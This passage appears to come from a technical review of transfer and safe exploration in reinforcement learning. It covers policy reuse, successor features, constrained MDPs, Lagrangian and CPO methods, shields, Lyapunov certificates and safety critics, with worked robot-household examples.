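2. When a new task arrives, the program recalculates the rewards in the old records. A cup that landed on the shelf earned nothing when the task was to fill the sink, but it earns 1 when the task is to fill the shelf.
3. The program trains a policy on these relabelled records before the robot practises the new task.
4. The robot practises, and the program continues training on a mixture of new records and selected old ones.

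The selection is needed because new rewards do not correct for changed dynamics. A record of a firm grip on a dry glass is misleading when the glasses are wet. The program trains a classifier to estimate the probability c that a record came from the new task rather than an old one. It keeps an old record only if c/(1 − c) is above a threshold. As new records accumulate, the old ones make up a smaller share of the training data. Without this filter, the robot learned a worse policy.

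Xie and Finn tested the method in simulation on sequences of ten valve-turning tasks and sixteen key-insertion tasks, with 50,000 steps of practice per task. They ran five random sequences of each kind. The figures below are average success rates at the end of each task.

| Method | Valve turning | Key insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from scratch | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Learning from scratch with twice the practice | 0.85 | 0.69 |
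| Fine-tuning the previous network | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Stored experience with new weights | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Stored experience with the previous weights | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Fine-tuning raised success with keys but lowered it with valves, from 0.59 to 0.50. Xie and Finn suspect that it hurt with valves because some turn clockwise and others anticlockwise. The drop is less than twice its standard error, so on its own it is modest evidence of harmful transfer. Adding the previous weights to the stored experience made a larger difference, lowering success by 0.21 with valves and 0.25 with keys (last two rows).

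The content of the stored experience mattered more than the number of tasks it came from. On a new task that required inserting a key horizontally, success was 0.48 after one earlier task and 0.54 after three, all of them vertical. It rose to 0.81 after five tasks, one of them horizontal, and to 0.84 after seven, two of them horizontal.

Xie and Finn then had a real robot arm learn ten tasks, including capping a bottle and inserting a block. With 10,000 steps of practice per task, or about 33 minutes of movement, the arm finished an average of 0.75 centimetres from the goal on the nine tasks after the first, compared with 1.83 centimetres when learning from scratch. They also observed, but did not measure, that the arm spent less time exploring places irrelevant to the task. The method assumes that the robot's body stays the same and that the program has a reward rule it can apply to old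 records, which a user's rating of past work does not provide.

### Choosing among stored policies

An agent can also keep a library of old policies and use one of them to guide its practice on a new task, which is called *policy reuse*. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Fernández and Veloso, 2006) describes the standard early version. At each step, the agent follows the old policy with probability p. Otherwise it takes either the action that the new policy rates highest or a random one. In the paper's experiments, p started at 1 in every attempt and shrank by 5 per cent per step, and so the agent relied less and less on the old policy. When it wasn't following the old policy, its chance of acting randomly also fell with each step. By the 15th step, the agent followed the old policy about half the time and split the rest about equally between the new policy and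 random actions. By the 46th step, it followed the new policy about 80 per cent of the time.

The old policy takes the agent to a useful part of the environment, and the new policy learns what to do from there. This works if the new goal is near the old one. Fernández and Veloso tested it on a simulated robot in an office with several rooms, where reaching the goal earned 1 point, discounted for the time it took. Reusing a policy whose goal was in the same room as the new goal brought the average reward above 0.15 within 100 attempts. When they reused policies for very different tasks, the average stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch.

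The agent does not need to know in advance which stored policy fits the new task. It records the average reward it earns while using each stored policy as a guide, and chooses the more rewarding ones more often. It also tracks the reward from following the new policy alone, so it can stop relying on the library. In the office, the agent identified the best guide within 25 attempts. But it discovers that a policy fits badly by following it, which does no harm in a simulated office but may cause damage in a real kitchen.

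A library also takes up memory. Fernández and Veloso's agent adds a policy only if it is different enough from those already stored, and according to Bossens and Sobey, this allowed it to learn 50 office tasks with 14 policies. Bossens and Sobey instead fix the size of the library beforehand, based on how many tasks one policy can solve accurately. In a pole-balancing problem with 27 variants, their method reduced the number of policies by up to a factor of five. When the library was too small, the agents showed both forgetting and harmful transfer. *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) combines policy reuse with advice from a teacher, for problems in which exploration is dangerous.

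### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

In policy reuse, the agent has to try each old policy on the new task. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) shows how the agent can instead calculate an old policy's value on the new task, provided that only the reward has changed.

Their method describes each step by a list of numbers φ, called features, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

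r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The weights w define the task. While it learns a policy, the agent also learns that policy's *successor features* ψ(s, a), the expected discounted total of each feature if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Successor features obey the same kind of equation as a value function, with φ in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′, a′)]

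Here a′ is the action that the policy chooses in s′. The value of the i-th stored policy on any task with weights w is then

Qᵢ(s, a) = ψᵢ(s, a) · w

For a new task, the agent only has to learn w, which it can estimate by fitting the rewards it receives to the features it observes.

A cleaning robot might have two features, dust removed and noise made. From its starting position, policy A has successor features (10, 8) and policy B has (6, 1). If someone is asleep, the weights might be (1, −1), so that a unit of noise cancels a unit of dust removed. A scores 10 − 8 = 2 and B scores 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot chooses B. If the house is empty and the weights are (1, −0.2), A scores 8.4 and B scores 5.8, so the robot chooses A. The choice changes at a noise weight of −4/7, or about −0.57. The robot can make these choices without having tried either policy under the new weights.

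The robot can also combine the two policies. In each state it calculates the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value:

π(s) = the action a that maximises maxᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*. They prove that if the values are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state. It can be better than all of them, for example if A is the better choice in the living room and B is better outside the bedroom. If each estimated value can be wrong by up to ε, the new policy may fall short of the best stored one by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when γ is 0.9.

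A second theorem compares the new policy with the best possible one for the new task:

Q\*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) × (φₘₐₓ × minⱼ ‖w − wⱼ‖ + ε)

Q\* is the value of the best policy and Q that of the combined policy. The stored policies are optimal for tasks with weights wⱼ, so the minimum is the distance from the new task to the nearest old one. φₘₐₓ is the maximum length of the feature list. If γ is 0.9, the values are exact, and both φₘₐₓ and the length of w are 1, every policy scores between −10 and 10. The agent then loses at most 2 points if the nearest old task is at a distance of 0.1. At a distance of 1, the bound is 20 points, which is the entire range of possible scores, so it doesn't rule out even the worst policy.

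In their main experiment, a simulated agent moved through four rooms, collecting objects on its way to a goal. The rewards for three kinds of object changed 250 times, once every 20,000 steps. The agent with successor features earned more than twice the average reward of an agent using a version of Fernández and Veloso's policy reuse, and that agent earned about twice as much as one using ordinary Q-learning. In a second experiment, a simulated two-jointed arm trained on four of twelve targets and also improved on the eight it had not practised. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to tasks whose rewards are not exact weighted sums of the features.

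The guarantee applies once the agent has a good estimate of w. Until the robot learns that someone is asleep, it will use the weights for an empty house and choose A. A designer could avoid relying on the weights by limiting the noise feature directly, which makes the task a constrained problem.

### Optimistic starting values

Successor features should give the agent accurate values before it acts, whereas another family of methods deliberately starts with values that are too high. R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, initially gives every action the highest value any action could have, which is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 if the largest reward is 1 and γ is 0.95. The agent always takes the action with the highest estimate, so it keeps trying unfamiliar actions until experience brings their estimates down.

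Optimism matters because an agent may never correct an estimate that is too low. Suppose the best action is worth 8 and the agent's current choice is worth 5. If the agent starts with an estimate of 12 for the best action, it tries the action and learns its true value. If it starts with an estimate of 3, it keeps its current choice and never learns that the other action is better. R-Max's guarantee therefore requires each starting value to be at least as high as the true value. The guarantee limits the number of mistakes, meaning steps on which the agent's behaviour is worse than the best by more than a set margin.

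Starting every action at 20 wastes a lot of practice on actions that are never any good. In lifelong learning, the agent can use earlier tasks to set lower starting values that are still optimistic. This is the idea behind MaxQInit, the method that Abel and colleagues propose. For each action in each state, the agent starts with the highest value it has learned for that action in any earlier task:

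Q₀(s, a) = max Q_M(s, a), over all earlier tasks M

An action starts with a high estimated value if it was excellent in even one earlier task. If it was poor in every earlier task, its estimated value starts low, so the agent need not test it again.

This works only if the agent has met enough tasks. Abel and colleagues require at least ln δ / ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of the rarest task and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 21 equally likely tasks and δ at 0.05, the agent needs about 62, which gives any particular task a 95 per cent chance of having come up at least once. It needs about 124 for a 95 per cent chance that all 21 have come up. Until it has met enough tasks, the agent sets every action's initial value to the maximum.

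In small grid worlds, agents that used MaxQInit learned at least as fast as agents whose starting values were set to the maximum, and often faster. MaxQInit also helped when the agent had met only 20 tasks, fewer than a strong guarantee would require. *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also seeks a starting value that is lower but still optimistic.

Abel and colleagues describe MaxQInit as a means of "safely accelerating learning", but "safely" refers to the limit on mistakes, under which a slow route and a broken glass each count as one mistake. The limit also depends on drawing the agent towards untried actions, which a cautious agent should avoid until it has some evidence about them. MaxQInit makes this problem worse by setting its starting values to the maximum over earlier tasks. If stacking worked well with plastic cups in one kitchen, a robot using MaxQInit will start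 with a high value for stacking in a kitchen with crystal glasses.

Actions the agent has not tried often enough to evaluate keep the maximum value. If a supervisor had always kept the robot away from the stove, the robot would therefore begin the next task with the highest possible estimate for touching the stove. Lower starting values would make the robot more careful, but it would lose the guarantee and might never discover that stacking plastic cups is fine. To be careful around the stove and still try stacking cups, the robot needs a separate estimate of danger.

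### When transfer fails

Harmful transfer still occurs in current experiments. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured transfer between pairs of tasks by training an agent from scratch on one task and then fine-tuning it on another. On a sequence of simulated robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, transfer was negative for most pairs. For three of the tasks, training first on almost any other task did harm. Transfer was considerably better between variants of the video game Space Invaders.

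Some of this harm may come from the training procedure rather than from differences between the tasks. In the Meta-World experiments, transfer was lower than expected even when an agent was fine-tuned on the task it had just learned. One explanation, which the paper cites from earlier work, is that the program emptied the store of past experience and reset the last layer of the network at the start of each task, so the agent initially learned from almost random actions. Xie and Finn kept the past experience, which removes part of this cause, but inherited weights still lowered success in their experiments.

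*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* lists three conditions for positive forward transfer. The new task must leave room for improvement, something must preserve the old knowledge, and that knowledge must come from a suitable earlier task. The last condition is hard to check in advance. Valves that look alike may turn in opposite directions, as in Xie and Finn's simulations, and the agent may not find this out until it turns one. Taylor and Stone cite a 2005 study that proposed three measures of task similarity and found that none was always best.

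Changed dynamics cause a different failure, because successor features are expected totals under the old dynamics. If the robot's brush wears out, policy A may remove 4 units of dust instead of 10 while making the same noise. Its true score in the empty house is then 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, below the 5.8 that B still scores if it uses another brush, but the robot still calculates 8.4 for A and chooses it. Learning new weights will not reliably correct this, since the error is in ψ. The robot has to relearn the successor features from data it collects while cleaning with the worn brush.

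Misleading features are harder to detect, because the agent's predictions can all be correct. Suppose a software agent describes payments by two features, the amount paid and the time taken. One stored policy pays the account on file, and another first checks the account number on the invoice. Both pay the same amount, but the first is faster, so it scores higher whenever the reward penalises time. If the supplier changes banks, the first policy sends the money to the old account. Rewarding slower payments would make the agent choose the second policy, but it would equally favour any other policy that took as long. No choice of weights can penalise a payment for going to the wrong account, because neither feature records which account received the money.

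## What it means to perform safely while learning

If the payment agent had a feature that recorded which account received the money, its designers could limit payments to the wrong account. They would still have to decide when the limit applies, because an agent can break it many times during training and still stay within it afterward.

Suppose a household accepts one broken plate a week while its robot learns to load the dishwasher. Over six weeks the robot breaks 8, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 plates. Judged only on week six, the robot is well within the limit. But the household has lost 15 plates, an average of 2.5 a week, and the robot exceeded the limit by 7, 3 and 1 in the first three weeks, a total excess of 11. Crediting the robot for the two weeks without breakages would lower the total excess to 9, but those weeks don't undo the earlier breakages.

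Some guarantees cover only the final policy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) distinguishes relaxed feasibility, which allows the returned policy to exceed the limit slightly, from strict feasibility, which does not allow it to exceed the limit. The plate robot would meet the strict version. The guarantee in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers more than the final policy. Its algorithm starts with an estimation phase in which policies may be unsafe, and with high probability every policy after that phase is safe. The total violation then stops growing, just as the robot's total stays at 11 if it never breaks another plate. This may be good enough for a robot that breaks plates, but not for one that could start a fire during the estimation phase.

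Researchers have also proposed standards that apply throughout training. The agent may have to keep its expected cost below a limit, avoid forbidden states, remain able to return to earlier states, or perform at least as well as a policy that people already trust.

### A limit on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost C and a limit d to the usual tuple. The cost gives each step a number, as the reward does, such as 1 for a broken plate and 0 otherwise. A policy π is feasible if its expected discounted cost stays within the limit:

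J_C(π) = E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep one or more costs within their respective limits. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that linear programming finds the best policy when the number of states is finite and the dynamics are known. A robot that is still learning, however, doesn't know the dynamics.

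Most methods turn the limit into a penalty and adjust the penalty during training. They look for a solution to

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π: J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where J_R is the expected reward and λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, is the price of one unit of cost. *SGPC* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The program learns one value estimate for reward and another for cost, then alternates between improving the policy at the current price and correcting the price. A simple correction is λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d)), where α is a step size. The designers no longer have to guess the right penalty for a fall, as they did for the stacked cups.

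This is what happens to the price in the plate example if it starts at 0 and α is 0.1:

| Week | Plates broken | Above the limit | Price per plate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

During the worst week, the robot receives no penalty for a broken plate, because the penalty rises only after breakages. By week five the penalty is falling again, and if it falls far enough, the robot will get more reward by being careless. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute oscillations and frequent violations to this kind of lag and to sensitivity to settings such as α. A common remedy is PID control, an engineering method that also accounts for how fast the error is changing. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization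 via World Model Learning* (2025) credits it with solving the oscillation problem, but Zhang and colleagues list PID versions among the methods that still oscillate.

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to hold the limit at every update. It calculates the penalty afresh each time instead of carrying a price forward. From the policies close to the current one, πₖ, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward that also satisfies

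J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d

A_C(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state s compared with following πₖ. The agent estimates the average from states it visited under πₖ, so the prediction is reliable only if the new policy visits similar ones. That is why the update has to be small. Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost of the new policy is at most

d + √(2b) γε/(1 − γ)²

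where b is the largest permitted change in the policy (measured by KL divergence) and ε is the largest average value of A_C, ignoring its sign, that the new policy has in any state. If b is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, the second term is about 140. But if an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so with these values the bound rules out nothing.

Their experiments are better evidence than the bound. Simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle while staying inside a narrower safe area, or for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every environment. A method that carried a multiplier forward usually ended within the limit but did not stay within it throughout. On a four-legged robot, this method seemed to be doing well until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the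 multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward. Fixed penalties did even worse on the four-legged robot, which incurred very high costs with a penalty of 1 and never learned to earn any reward with a penalty of 5.

CPO's guarantee assumes that the first policy is already feasible. A robot that breaks eight plates in its first week doesn't start with such a policy, so CPO can at best make updates that only reduce the cost until it reaches the limit. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) also aim to keep expected cost within a limit during training, by replacing that limit with a set of local linear constraints.

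An agent can keep to a limit on expected cost and still behave unacceptably. If the designers count a burned person as 50 broken plates, a 2 per cent chance of burning someone each week has an expected cost of 1, which is within the household's limit. Over a year, however, the chance of at least one burn is about 65 per cent. Discounting also reduces the cost assigned to later harm. With γ at 0.99, a plate that breaks 200 steps into an attempt adds only 0.13 to the cost, so the robot could break seven at that point and stay under 1.

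When the task changes, the cost function may no longer fit. If the robot moves on from loading the dishwasher to ironing, the old cost function won't penalize it for scorching shirts. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers often have a fairly good model of how a robot moves, whereas safety constraints are specific to the task and hard to write down. The old multiplier, which sets how heavily cost counts against reward, can also be wrong for the new task. If the new task gives twice as much reward for the same work, each unit of cost counts only half as much relative to that reward.

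### Forbidden states

Günster and colleagues compare the limit on expected total cost with two kinds of limit that apply at every step. A chance constraint keeps the probability of violation at each step below some threshold, and a hard constraint permits no violation at all. Under a chance constraint, the risk of at least one violation can grow with the number of steps. An agent with a 0.001 chance of violation at each step, independent of the other steps, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps. A hard constraint avoids this, but Günster and colleagues observe that nobody can enforce one where outcomes are random.

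Blocking the last action before a violation isn't enough. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes safe states, in which the agent satisfies the constraints now, from feasible states, from which it will keep satisfying them under its policy. An arm swinging a glass towards a wall at full speed is in a safe state until the glass touches the wall, but it may already be unable to stop in time.

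*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) describes two kinds of function that can certify that a system stays safe. A barrier function limits how quickly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. A simple one might require the arm's speed towards the wall, in centimetres per second, to be no greater than its distance from the wall in centimetres, so at 5 centimetres the arm could approach at 5 centimetres per second at most. A Lyapunov function decreases as the system approaches a desired state.

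Perkins and Barto used a Lyapunov function L to design the controllers that their agent switched between. If every controller lowers L by at least Δ at each step until the system reaches the target set, the agent gets there within L/Δ steps (rounded up), whichever controllers it picks. In one experiment, the agent had to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly, so it had to build up energy by swinging the pendulum back and forth. In the experiment's units, the pendulum needs an energy of 2 to balance upright, and L is 2 minus its present energy. Both controllers always raised the energy until it reached 2, then stopped so that the agent could not damage the equipment by adding more.

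The table compares this agent with one that used simpler controllers and had no guarantee. Each trained for 20,000 trials in 25 separate runs.

| | Lyapunov controllers | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the first ten learning trials | 100% | 88.4% |
| Average time in those trials | 25.4 s | 317 s |
| Longest trial | 35.2 s | 900 s (time limit) |
| Average time in the last 1,000 tests | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |

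Another agent had the two Lyapunov controllers and two others that only pushed in one direction. It succeeded in 96 per cent of its first ten tests, so the guarantee depended on the agent having no unsafe controllers to choose from. The last row of the table shows that the guarantee made the agent slower. At the end of each swing, the pendulum is almost still and gains little energy. Pushing briefly against the motion would save time by turning the pendulum round sooner, but the Lyapunov controllers never do this because it lowers the pendulum's energy.

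Perkins and Barto concede that when engineers know the dynamics well enough for this analysis, the agent could learn in simulation, where safety isn't an issue. The method is therefore least needed when it is easiest to apply. They mention Lyapunov functions that hold for a family of dynamics as one way forward. These could also cover a new task if its dynamics belong to the same family.

A *shield* lets the agent keep its ordinary actions and blocks the dangerous ones. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, review two arrangements. The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. For absolute guarantees, a program computes the shield from a model of the surroundings, on the assumption that they always make the worst possible move:

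1. It marks every forbidden state.
2. It also marks any state from which the surroundings can force the agent into a marked state, whatever the agent does.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to mark.

The agent may then take any action that is certain to keep it in unmarked states. In Könighofer and colleagues' example, wind can push a drone off course, and the program marks cells up to three steps away from a building.

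When no action is safe, the practical solution is to lower the requirement. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a way to verify beforehand that a shield will always have a safe action available. Designers can also accept a small probability of failure, but they have to add it up carefully. Könighofer and colleagues consider a four-step mission in which the total risk must not exceed 10 per cent and one action has a 10 per cent chance of failure. The agent can take that action once and stay within the limit. However, if the shield only checks whether the agent could keep the *remaining* risk within 10 per cent by being careful from then on, it will allow the action at every step, and the total risk rises to 34 per cent.

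A robot can avoid every forbidden state and still be useless, for instance by leaving all the plates on the table so that none can fall. Perkins and Barto's agent doesn't have this problem because it is also guaranteed to reach its goal. A robot can also do harm without entering any state on the forbidden list, for example by hanging a dish towel over a lit burner when the list doesn't cover that.

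On a new task, the model or the certificate may be wrong. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees hold only relative to its model. To keep the model small, engineers leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. In the drone example, that may include the temperature. If they also left temperature out of the model for a robot that loads the dishwasher, and the robot later had to cook, its shield would let it put a plastic bowl on a hot stove.

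### The ability to return

R-Max and many similar exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can eventually make up for any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break first. They require the agent to preserve its way back. The agent sets out from a home state s₀, and at a random time T someone recalls it. Its exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

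P(the agent gets back to s₀ after the recall) ≥ δ

The probability covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about the dynamics.

Moldovan and Abbeel show why some simpler definitions don't work. A list of forbidden actions fails because the same action in the same state can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next. Requiring only that a way back exists also fails, because the agent may not know which way that is. If one of two corridors leads back to the charging dock and the other to a flight of stairs, a robot that can't tell them apart is not safe.

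An agent can also misjudge risk by planning with its average belief. Suppose a door either always opens from the inside or never does, with equal probability. A robot that goes in has an even chance of being trapped for good. But if it planned with the average, in which the door opens on half of all attempts, it would conclude that it could get out by trying repeatedly.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a pessimistic estimate that takes less computation. Their program first finds the return policy with the best estimated chance of getting home from each state. It then picks the exploration policy expected to yield the most new information while keeping the estimated chance of return at δ or above. After each step, it updates its beliefs and repeats both calculations. In one small test,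 a move had a one in five chance of cutting off the way home, and the program treated the chance as two in five.

They tested the method in a simulation of a Mars rover that could drive down slopes of 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to get out. The rover had 15,000 steps to explore an area of two square kilometres. Its score was how much it reduced uncertainty (entropy) about the heights of the terrain.

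| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

Without a required chance of getting home, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. It did as badly when the program planned with average beliefs, even with a required chance of 0.98. The high score at 0.70 is a weak reason to choose that level, because the rover may still have a 30 per cent chance of not getting home, and these results come from one stretch of terrain.

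This standard's protection depends on how home is defined. If home means the charging dock, the robot can break plates in the kitchen and still meet the standard by driving back to the dock. If home means the kitchen as it was before, the robot can't boil an egg, because cooking can't be undone. The software agent has the same difficulty, because useful actions such as paying an invoice are often irreversible.

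A new task can invalidate the model behind the return policy. A robot that has always returned to its dock by pushing open a swing door may be unable to return in a new house where the door latches behind it.

### At least as good as a trusted policy

If a household's robot already works tolerably well, the household may ask only that learning not make it worse. Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh provide a method for this in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). The user sets a minimum level of performance, such as that of the current policy, and an acceptable chance of error, such as 5 per cent. The algorithm uses some of the current policy's records to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. It returns the candidate only if the test shows with enough confidence that the candidate meets the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution,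 and the robot keeps its current policy.

The algorithm can test the candidate without running it by reweighting the records. Suppose the current policy carries two glasses at once on 10 per cent of trips, and the candidate would do so on 50 per cent. Each recorded trip with two glasses then counts as five trips, and each trip with one glass counts as 5/9 of a trip. Suppose also that the reward for a trip is between 0 and 1, the current policy averages 0.80 and the estimate for the candidate is 0.85. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound on the error of an average, then requires about 15,000 recorded trips for 95 per cent confidence that the candidate is no worse, though sharper bounds require fewer.

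Longer tasks are harder to evaluate because the weights multiply. If the algorithm evaluates whole chores of ten trips, a record in which the robot carried two glasses every time gets a weight of nearly ten million. A few such records can outweigh all the others, so in practice the candidate has to stay close to the current policy.

The fixed minimum matters over a long working life because small losses can compound. Achiam and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose in one update, but they measure that loss against the previous policy. An agent that lost 1 per cent of its reward in each of 100 updates would end up with about 37 per cent of its original reward. Test errors also accumulate. If the robot tested one bad candidate on each of 200 tasks, with a 5 per cent chance of error each time, it could adopt as many as ten of them on average.

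This comparison measures safety only as well as the reward does. If the robot earns reward for delivering glasses quickly and loses little for breaking them, a fast policy that breaks one in twenty may score higher than a careful one. If the trusted policy already breaks a plate every week, a new policy can meet this standard while breaking plates just as often.

When the task changes, people may no longer have reason to trust the policy. Reweighting does not correct for changed dynamics, and neither do the relabelled rewards in Xie and Finn's method. Going back to the trusted policy may not help either if that policy drops wet glasses. García and Fernández's helicopter agent has this weakness because it returns to its original policy in unfamiliar situations, where that policy is least likely to have been tried.

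### Violations in current methods

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define safe reinforcement learning as dealing with safety constraints during both learning and deployment. Recent papers suggest that methods based on expected cost still have trouble during learning. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, report that existing algorithms often exceed their safety limits significantly in training. They attribute much of this to underestimated cost values, which lead the agent to take risks it wrongly judges acceptable. Their method stores unsafe states and adds a cost for approaching them again.

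Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, find that training often becomes unstable near the limit, and they gradually increase the penalty before the agent reaches it. According to *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026), methods whose multipliers oscillate keep returning to policies with high reward and high risk.

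These researchers all propose new methods, so they have a reason to dwell on the faults of the old ones, but their complaints fit what Achiam and colleagues saw in 2017. Harm could still occur with the improvements they claim. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74 per cent fewer violations, and even that best case would leave the plate robot about three plates over its limit.

Such figures are hard to compare between tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, the scale of the cost depends on the task. A cost may come from touching a hazard, moving it, leaving a safe area or going too fast. The figures also depend on whether researchers measure all of training or only the end. The plate robot, for example, would have a perfect score if only its last week counted. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares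 how methods track their limits over full training runs of two simulated walking robots.

Methods with formal guarantees avoid some of these problems, but *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* notes that they often rely on restrictive assumptions, such as having a feasible policy to start from. The trusted policy, the shield's model and the Lyapunov function are also examples of the prior knowledge that García and Fernández say an agent needs.

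### Strict standards and the speed of learning

A common objection to strict safety standards is that they prevent learning. García and Fernández's helicopter agent, for example, took no risks and never found a better way to fly. The pendulum agent with Lyapunov controllers also ended up slower than the others. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* says that methods that confine the agent to an estimated safe set often become too conservative and earn little reward. Günster and colleagues found that their cautious method learned more slowly when the best policy was already within the limits.

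However, they found that it learned faster when the reward conflicted with the constraints. The Mars rover gained more than twice as much information with the strictest requirement as with none. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) disputes the general view that enforcing constraints during training lowers the final reward. It reports that keeping each policy close to a path through the interior of the permitted region improved performance and enforced the constraints more tightly. Strict enforcement seems to help when a mistake would end the learning, as it did in the crater, but to be a disadvantage when the agent could have recovered and tried again.

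The agent can also start with a strict standard and relax it as evidence accumulates. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues do this in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), in these steps:

1. The agent starts with a controller that works in a small region around a safe state.
2. It collects data inside that region, where it is least certain about the dynamics.
3. It uses the data to update a statistical model that gives a range of plausible outcomes for each action.
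4. It extends the region to states from which a Lyapunov function falls under every plausible outcome, and goes back to the second step.

In their simulation, the agent improved its control of an upright pendulum without letting it fall. The method relies on nearby states behaving similarly, much as Plaut and colleagues' agent does when it reuses a mentor's answer. If a small step can take the robot from dry tiles to ice, data from the tiles will not justify extending the region.

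Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer can also accept more actions as it learns. In one grid world, it rejected a move because it had no known way back, then accepted the move after seeing more of the map. Other methods relax the safety standard based on the agent's record. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that allow more risk as the agent becomes more proficient, and Günster and colleagues loosen their threshold when the measured cost is below budget. A good record is weaker evidence than a better map, since a robot that has broken nothing for a month may not have handled anything fragile.

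Changing the safety standard can disturb learning. Könighofer and colleagues note that learning algorithms that normally converge still do so with a shield, as long as the shield doesn't change over time. Günster and colleagues' method converts each action the policy chooses into a safe one, so when the constraint changes, the same choice has a different effect and training can fail. They solved this by having the agent learn the value of the action it actually performs.

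A region that the agent has widened on one task may be too wide for the next. Six weeks of loading dry plates may justify a faster grip and a higher stack, but not with wet glasses. The robot could return to its small starting region for every new task, which would be safe as long as its starting controller still worked there, but it would have to widen the region all over again. To keep some of the wider region, it needs to distinguish evidence that is still valid, such as its arm's stopping distance, from evidence that applied only to the plates.

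## Learning from earlier tasks which actions are dangerous

A robot can carry evidence about danger from one task to the next if it stores that evidence separately from its policy. A policy for loading the dishwasher doesn't help much with setting the table, but squeezing a glass too hard breaks it in both tasks. The robot can also gather the evidence where failures do little harm. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) suggests using simulators, robots that move slowly, sessions with a person present, and records of past accidents. Its method, SQRL, trains a safety critic in such a setting and then uses it to restrict what the agent may do on a new task.

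### The safety critic

A *safety critic* is a learned function that estimates the chance of later failure if the agent takes a given action in a given state. Training it requires a signal I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure, such as the robot having fallen or dropped an object, and 0 otherwise. This requirement is modest because it is much easier to detect that a robot has dropped a cup than to list beforehand every movement that leads to dropping one.

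A classifier trained directly on I(s) would recognise a failure only once it had happened. SQRL passes the signal back to earlier steps with a Bellman equation, like the one for value functions:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ_safe × E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

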